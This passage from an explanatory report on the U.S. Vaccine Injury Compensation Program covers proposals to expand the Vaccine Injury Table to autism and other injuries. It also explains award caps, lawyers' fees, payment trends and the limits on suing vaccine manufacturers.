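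The new administration delayed the rule, and in March HHS (2021) proposed to rescind it. The department now worried that the threat of lawsuits would discourage nurses and pharmacists from giving vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. It rescinded the rule in April, before the removal took effect.

### Autism and the Table

Kennedy has suggested adding autism to the Table or broadening the definitions of encephalopathy and encephalitis so that autism cases could qualify, according to KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation*. In September 2025 Andrew Downing, an HHS adviser working on the program, said a team was looking for the best way to "capture" autism cases, according to law professor Peter Grossi's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

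More than 5,000 families filed petitions claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the court handled them together in the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. In six test cases, families argued that the cause was either the MMR vaccine combined with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in other vaccines, or thimerosal alone. Special masters rejected all six claims in 2009 and 2010, finding the evidence for a link very weak. The families had to prove causation, whereas a Table entry for autism would have let them rely on the Table's presumption instead.

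The scientific evidence has not become more favorable to the families since then. As of August 2026, Kennedy's own research effort had produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

Any such rule would have to go to the ACCV. The commission met in December 2025 for the first time in more than a year, according to the schedule in Bloomberg Law's *Childhood Vaccine Injuries Group to Meet Under Kennedy Pressure* (2025). The next month, HHS fired half of the commission's members, by Grossi's count. Grossi expects Kennedy to replace them with like-minded people, as he did on other vaccine committees.

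Grossi estimates that covering only "profound" autism, the most severe form, would cost more than $30 billion a year in awards. Older cases would add almost $100 billion if the usual filing deadline applied, or about $250 billion if families could use the eight-year look-back. He calls his assumptions conservative. But the estimates assume that the program would cover profound autism itself, and a broader definition of encephalopathy might cover only some of the children who have it.

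He therefore also estimates that 2% to 5% of the cases would be enough to empty the trust fund, which holds about $4.7 billion, since 5% of $100 billion and 2% of $250 billion both come to $5 billion. Older cases would account for most of this cost. Two percent of the annual $30 billion is $600 million, which is more than twice the program's net cost in fiscal 2025 but would take years to exhaust the fund.

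The share of children who would qualify depends on the wording of the rule. Grossi proposes that HHS test any draft against an existing survey that includes about 750 eight-year-olds with profound autism and a history of seizures or similar episodes. HHS could check how many of them had a seizure soon enough after a vaccination, and how many more would qualify under a looser rule. This count would probably overstate how many qualify under the current rule, because a seizure alone does not meet the definition of encephalopathy.

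The time window may matter as much as the definition. A child normally receives four doses of DTaP by the age of 18 months. If the window is three days after each dose, the four windows cover about 2% of those 18 months. If it is 30 days, they cover about 22%, so roughly ten times as many unrelated seizures would fall within a window by chance.

### The petition to add more than 300 injuries

On March 20, 2026, the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group allied with Kennedy, petitioned him to add more than 300 injuries to the Table. It gave 60 days' notice that it would sue if he did not begin the process, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026). Its lawyer, Aaron Siri, has worked with Kennedy on vaccine lawsuits but said he had not coordinated the petition with anyone in the government. The lawyers behind the petition all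 represent people claiming under the VICP, as the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) notes, so they stand to gain from a longer Table.

The petition relies on the Act's requirement that the Secretary list the injuries "associated with" a vaccine when he adds it to the Table. The petitioners argue that an association takes less evidence to establish than a cause, and that government-commissioned reviews such as the one from 2012 are enough to establish an association. They leave out injuries for which that review ruled out a causal link, but include those for which it was inconclusive.

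The wording gives them some support, but it comes from subsection (e), on adding vaccines. Subsection (c), on adding and deleting injuries, does not use the phrase "associated with", and the Act introduces the original Table as a list of injuries "resulting from" vaccines. An injury is also not "associated with" a vaccine just because the government has studied it. In a Reuters report republished by Insurance Journal, the law professor Dorit Reiss objected that the petition treats analysis of a possible harm as establishing an association, even where the government found no evidence of one.

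Barkoff and colleagues replied in May that HHS has consistently required scientific evidence of a causal association, and that the petition would reverse this by adding injuries unless someone had disproved the link. HHS had also already examined the 2012 review when it wrote the 2017 rule. The petition's other main source is the leaflets manufacturers supply with vaccines, which list problems people have reported after vaccination, usually with a warning that such reports cannot reliably establish a cause.

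The ACCV's principle of favoring petitioners does not justify most of the list either, because it applies where there is credible evidence on both sides, and many of these injuries have little good evidence either way.

Even Barkoff and colleagues accept that the "clearly frivolous" test is very easy to pass. They asked Kennedy to examine the petition carefully, not to withhold it from the ACCV. Referring it would not commit him to adding anything to the Table, because he could still refuse and publish his reasons.

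In October 2026 HHS announced a separate vaccine injury initiative that includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). These measures do not change the Table, but they could produce more reports for people to cite in future requests.

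### What a court could overturn

The Congressional Research Service says courts could probably review any change to the Table under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the Secretary's legal powers, skips a required step or is "arbitrary and capricious," meaning that HHS has not given a reasonable explanation based on the evidence. If HHS added autism to the Table, it would have to explain why it no longer accepted its 2019 finding. Grossi argues that expanding the program in a way that destroyed it would also be arbitrary.

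The meaning of "associated with" is a question of law. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so HHS could not settle the question by adopting the petitioners' reading. To challenge a rule based on that reading in court, opponents would first need standing, which means showing that the rule harmed them in particular. That may be difficult when the rule's direct effect is to pay more people.

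### What a shorter vaccine schedule would do

Kennedy might also be able to shrink the program by removing whole vaccines from it. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, advising them only for certain risk groups or after "shared clinical decision-making," in which parents decide with a doctor. A federal court in Massachusetts put the new schedule on hold in March, and the government appealed.

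In August President Trump endorsed a similar list in an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). The list moves flu and rotavirus vaccines, among others, to shared decisions. But the order cannot itself change the CDC's schedule, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026).

Even if the shorter schedule took effect, no vaccine would automatically leave the Table. The Act requires the Secretary to add vaccines that the CDC recommends "for routine administration" to children, but it has no provision for withdrawn recommendations. It gives him express power to delete injuries but no such power to delete vaccines. He could argue that a vaccine recommended only under shared clinical decision-making no longer qualifies. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the program already covers the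 meningococcal B vaccine, which the CDC recommends only on that basis, and that no court has interpreted "for routine administration".

Removing flu vaccine from the Table would have the largest effect, since it has accounted for about three-quarters of compensated petitions in recent years. People injured by flu shots could no longer claim from the program, but they could sue the manufacturer, which would lose its protection from lawsuits. The manufacturer might still owe the 75-cent tax on every dose, because only Congress can repeal it.

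## What the program pays: awards, caps and lawyers' fees

Congress set no limit on the total a petitioner can receive, but it capped the payment for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set the payment for a death at the same amount. It has not raised either figure since 1986. The trust fund also pays the petitioner's lawyer, sometimes even when the petition fails.

### What an award covers

Section 300aa-15 of the U.S. Code lists four kinds of compensation for injuries from vaccines given since the program opened:

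| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable past and future costs that nobody else covers |
| Lost earnings | Actual and expected losses, with a different rule for people injured as children |
| Pain, suffering and emotional distress | Up to $250,000 |
| Death | $250,000, paid to the estate |

Care includes medical treatment, special education, job training, counseling, equipment and travel. If someone needs custodial care, the award must be large enough to let them live at home. The program does not pay for anything that health insurance or another public program covers, except that it pays before Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

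Compensation for an adult's lost earnings depends on what that person earned and could have expected to earn. Most children have no earnings record, so the law uses the average pay of private-sector workers outside farming, minus taxes and the average cost of health insurance. Their parents' jobs don't affect the amount. The payment covers earnings from age 18, and only if the injury is severe enough to make a loss likely.

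The law bars punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant. It also generally limits awards to the needs of the injured person, so parents cannot claim for their own distress.

The fund pays a lump sum, even for care that will last decades. The payment is the present value of the future costs, meaning the amount that would cover them if invested today. For a steady yearly cost, the formula is:

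**present value = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r**

where *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of years. At 2% interest, care costing $50,000 a year for 40 years has a present value of about $1.37 million, not $2 million. At 4%, it is about $990,000. The special master can order that some or all of the money go toward an annuity, which pays the injured person a regular income.

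### When the injured person dies

An estate can recover more than the $250,000 death payment. The leading case, the Federal Circuit's *Zatuchni v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2008), concerned Barbara Snyder, who received an MMR vaccine in 1992 at age 45 and developed chronic pain. She eventually had to stop working and needed a walker and a nurse's aide. She died in April 2005, more than 11 years after filing her petition. Days later, a special master who did not know she had died rejected the petition.

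The Court of Federal Claims reversed that decision, and the special master then found that the vaccine had also led to Snyder's death. HHS accepted that it owed the estate the $250,000 death payment but argued that an estate could receive nothing more. The Federal Circuit let the estate keep another $554,323.90 for her expenses, lost income and suffering while she was alive. The judges noted that the Act lists the death payment alongside the other kinds of compensation, not as a substitute for them.

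However, an estate cannot recover the earnings the person would have made had they lived. Justia's summary of *Tembenis v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2013) describes a boy who developed a seizure disorder after a DTaP vaccine and died of it at seven, while his petition was pending. His estate received the death payment and $175,000 for his suffering and past expenses. The Federal Circuit struck out $659,955.61 for the wages he would have earned as an adult, because he died before the court entered a judgment awarding compensation.

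### The case for raising the $250,000 limits

The government's consumer price index has roughly tripled since 1986, so $250,000 then bought about as much as $750,000 does today. Inflation does not erode awards for care and lost earnings in the same way, because special masters base them on current costs and wages. The fixed death payment is hardest on the families of people who die soon after a vaccination, because those families have few other losses to claim.

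The low limits also weaken the bargain behind the program. A House committee expected the "relative certainty and generosity" of the awards to draw people away from lawsuits, according to a report the Federal Circuit quoted in *Zatuchni*. As the limits lose value, the awards become less generous, while manufacturers keep the same protection.

The main argument against higher caps is their cost. If a tenth of the 1,037 awards paid in fiscal 2025 had each been $350,000 larger, the fund would have paid out about $36 million more, most of that year's $49 million surplus. Caps also make awards more predictable and leave less to argue about, but a cap above the 1986 level would do this too.

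The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, which Representatives Doggett and Smucker introduced in July 2026, would raise the cap to $600,000. Rep. Lloyd Smucker's office calls this an adjustment for inflation, but it is about $150,000 less than a full adjustment would require. The figure probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. That version, from the 2021–22 Congress, would have raised both limits to $600,000, according to GW Law's *Proposed Laws Aim to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation*. Prices in 2021 were about two and a half times their 1986 level, so $600,000 would nearly have kept up with inflation then. Any new limit will also lose value unless Congress indexes it to rise automatically with prices.

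The current bill, H.R. 9672, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The legislation tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since then (*To amend the Public Health Service Act*, 2026).

### Who pays the lawyers

If a petitioner wins, the special master must also award reasonable lawyers' fees and costs. If the petitioner loses, the special master may still award them, as long as the petitioner brought the claim in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Lawyers cannot charge their clients anything more, so petitioners who win keep their whole award. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, the lawyer often takes about a third of the money.

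Congress wanted petitioners to be able to find good lawyers even for uncertain cases, so the program can pay substantial fees for a losing case. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Bruesewitz family had received $126,800 in fees and costs for a petition that failed.

Even a petition filed too late can qualify for lawyers' fees, the Supreme Court held in *Sebelius v. Cloer* (2013). Melissa Cloer first had symptoms in 1997, soon after a hepatitis B vaccine, but doctors did not diagnose her multiple sclerosis until 2003. She filed in 2005, long after the 36-month deadline. The government argued that a late petition was not "filed" and so could not earn fees. The justices rejected this reading because it contradicted the ordinary meaning of the word. They added that the first symptom of a vaccine injury can be hard to tell from an unrelated illness, so a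 claim made in good faith may turn out to be late.

The government had also warned that lawyers would file more late petitions, and that special masters would have to hold "shadow trials" on the merits of claims that could never succeed. HRSA does not count late petitions separately, but its figures show no surge in payments to lawyers in dismissed cases, which numbered 119 in fiscal 2015 and 106 in fiscal 2025.

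Lawyers are not guaranteed payment for a losing case, either. From fiscal 2016 through 2025, the fund made 1,179 payments in dismissed cases, while 2,463 petitions ended in dismissal. Special masters did not necessarily refuse fees in all the other cases, because some petitioners had no lawyer and some payments came in later years.

Special masters can also award interim fees before a case ends. These matter most in long disputes, where a lawyer may otherwise work unpaid for years while also paying for medical experts. HRSA's payment table shows no interim payments before fiscal 2008. In fiscal 2025 the fund made 88, averaging about $103,000.

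### Smaller awards and larger legal bills

Between fiscal 2015 and 2025, the number of awards doubled, but petitioners received less money in total and lawyers received three times as much:

| | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards to petitioners | 508 | 1,037 |
| Total paid to petitioners | $204.1 million | $142.9 million |
| Average award | $401,800 | $137,800 |
| Paid to lawyers, compensated cases | $14.5 million | $46.1 million |
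| Paid to lawyers, dismissed cases | $3.6 million | $8.6 million |
| Interim payments to lawyers | $3.1 million | $9.1 million |
| Lawyers' share of all payments | 9% | 31% |

The fund pays the lawyers' 31% separately, so it doesn't reduce petitioners' awards. Most of the increase in the lawyers' share came from larger legal bills. Their share would have reached 24% even if petitioners had received as much in 2025 as in 2015.

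The average award fell from about $554,000 in fiscal 2014 to $334,000 in fiscal 2016, then fell again from about $383,000 in fiscal 2018 to $138,000 in fiscal 2025. The usual explanation is that more claims now concern shoulder injuries, but this only partly fits the timing, because HHS didn't add the shoulder injury SIRVA to the Table until 2017.

Shoulder claims also cannot explain why the total fell, because adding small awards lowers the average but raises the total. The 508 awards in 2015 came to $204.1 million, and adding 529 shoulder awards to them would have brought the total above that. Petitioners instead received $61 million less than in 2015, so large awards must have become rarer or smaller.

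Payments to petitioners fell by 37% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, although the number of awards fell only from 927 to 885. Higher interest rates may be part of the reason. Rates had risen sharply by then, which reduces the lump sum needed for long-term care. In the earlier example, going from 2% to 4% cuts the lump sum by more than a quarter. The program may also have had fewer cases of severe, lifelong injury.

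Shoulder claims help explain the rise in total legal bills because they added cases, but they don't explain the rise in the average bill. In compensated cases, lawyers received about $28,500 per award in fiscal 2015 and $44,500 in fiscal 2025, not counting interim payments. That 56% increase outpaced consumer prices, which rose by about a third. A shift toward shoulder claims should have lowered the average bill, since a claim that meets the Table's definition needs no expert to prove causation.

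HRSA's payment figures are not enough to settle the matter, because they do not divide awards by injury or severity. They also combine lawyers' fees with costs such as expert witnesses, so they do not show whether lawyers charged higher rates, worked more hours or spent more on experts. The fund may also pay an award and the related legal fees in different years.

### Accept the judgment or sue

The U.S. Code's *Authority to bring actions* gives a petitioner 90 days after the final judgment to accept it or choose to sue. A petitioner who misses the deadline is treated as having accepted the judgment, so even a family that was awarded nothing must reject it in time if it wants to go to court.

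A petitioner can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days, or if the court has not entered judgment within 420 days. Neither period includes time when the case is suspended or when a judge has sent it back for reconsideration. After receiving formal notice that a deadline has passed, the petitioner has 30 days to withdraw or choose to continue. Decisions usually take much longer than these deadlines allow, so many petitioners get the option to leave and sue.

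Anyone who sues a manufacturer faces a much harder case. State law generally governs the lawsuit, but sections 300aa-22 and 300aa-23 of the U.S. Code add several limits:

- The manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper directions and warnings.
- If the manufacturer followed federal drug rules, the court presumes that its warnings were adequate. The plaintiff can overcome this by showing fraud or similar wrongdoing, or by producing clear and convincing evidence of carelessness.
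- The manufacturer does not have to warn patients directly, so a warning to doctors can be enough.
- A manufacturer that followed the rules owes punitive damages only if it committed fraud, wrongfully withheld information or broke the law in some other way related to the vaccine's safety or effectiveness.

The trial has separate stages for liability, ordinary damages and punitive damages. Neither side can use the Vaccine Injury Table or the special master's findings as evidence at any stage. Someone who won under the Table's presumption would therefore have to prove causation at trial.

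These limits protect manufacturers but not the people who give vaccines, so a petitioner with a shoulder injury who rejects an award could still sue a careless nurse or pharmacist under ordinary state law.

*Bruesewitz* also barred claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccine in April 1992, and doctors diagnosed residual seizure disorder and developmental delay. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, the year HHS removed residual seizure disorder from the Table. After losing, they rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design.

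The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. The case depended on what the Act means by side effects that were "unavoidable." Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that a vaccine could always be redesigned to avoid a side effect by leaving out the harmful ingredient. If plaintiffs could challenge the design, no side effect would be unavoidable and the word would have no purpose. He also pointed out that the Act mentions faulty manufacture and poor warnings, two of the three standard grounds for suing over a product, but not the third, faulty design.

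Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. On her reading, a side effect is "unavoidable" only if no feasible alternative design would eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. This would give the word "unavoidable" a purpose and still let some plaintiffs challenge a vaccine's design. Scalia objected that her test gave no standard for how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much.

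Under the majority's reading, injured people cannot make manufacturers pay for failing to adopt a safer design. Scalia answered that the Act makes federal agencies responsible for promoting better vaccines and compensates the injured through the program.

Few petitioners have rejected a judgment and sued a manufacturer, according to Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026), which attributes this to the program's relative speed in its first 30 years. The limits on lawsuits are probably another reason.

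Some members of Congress want to remove those limits. Representative Paul Gosar's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would end manufacturers' protection from lawsuits. Reason argues that a vaccine liability bill from Senator Rand Paul would cause the country to lose more vaccines. It favors fixing the program instead, the approach taken in the Doggett and Smucker bill.
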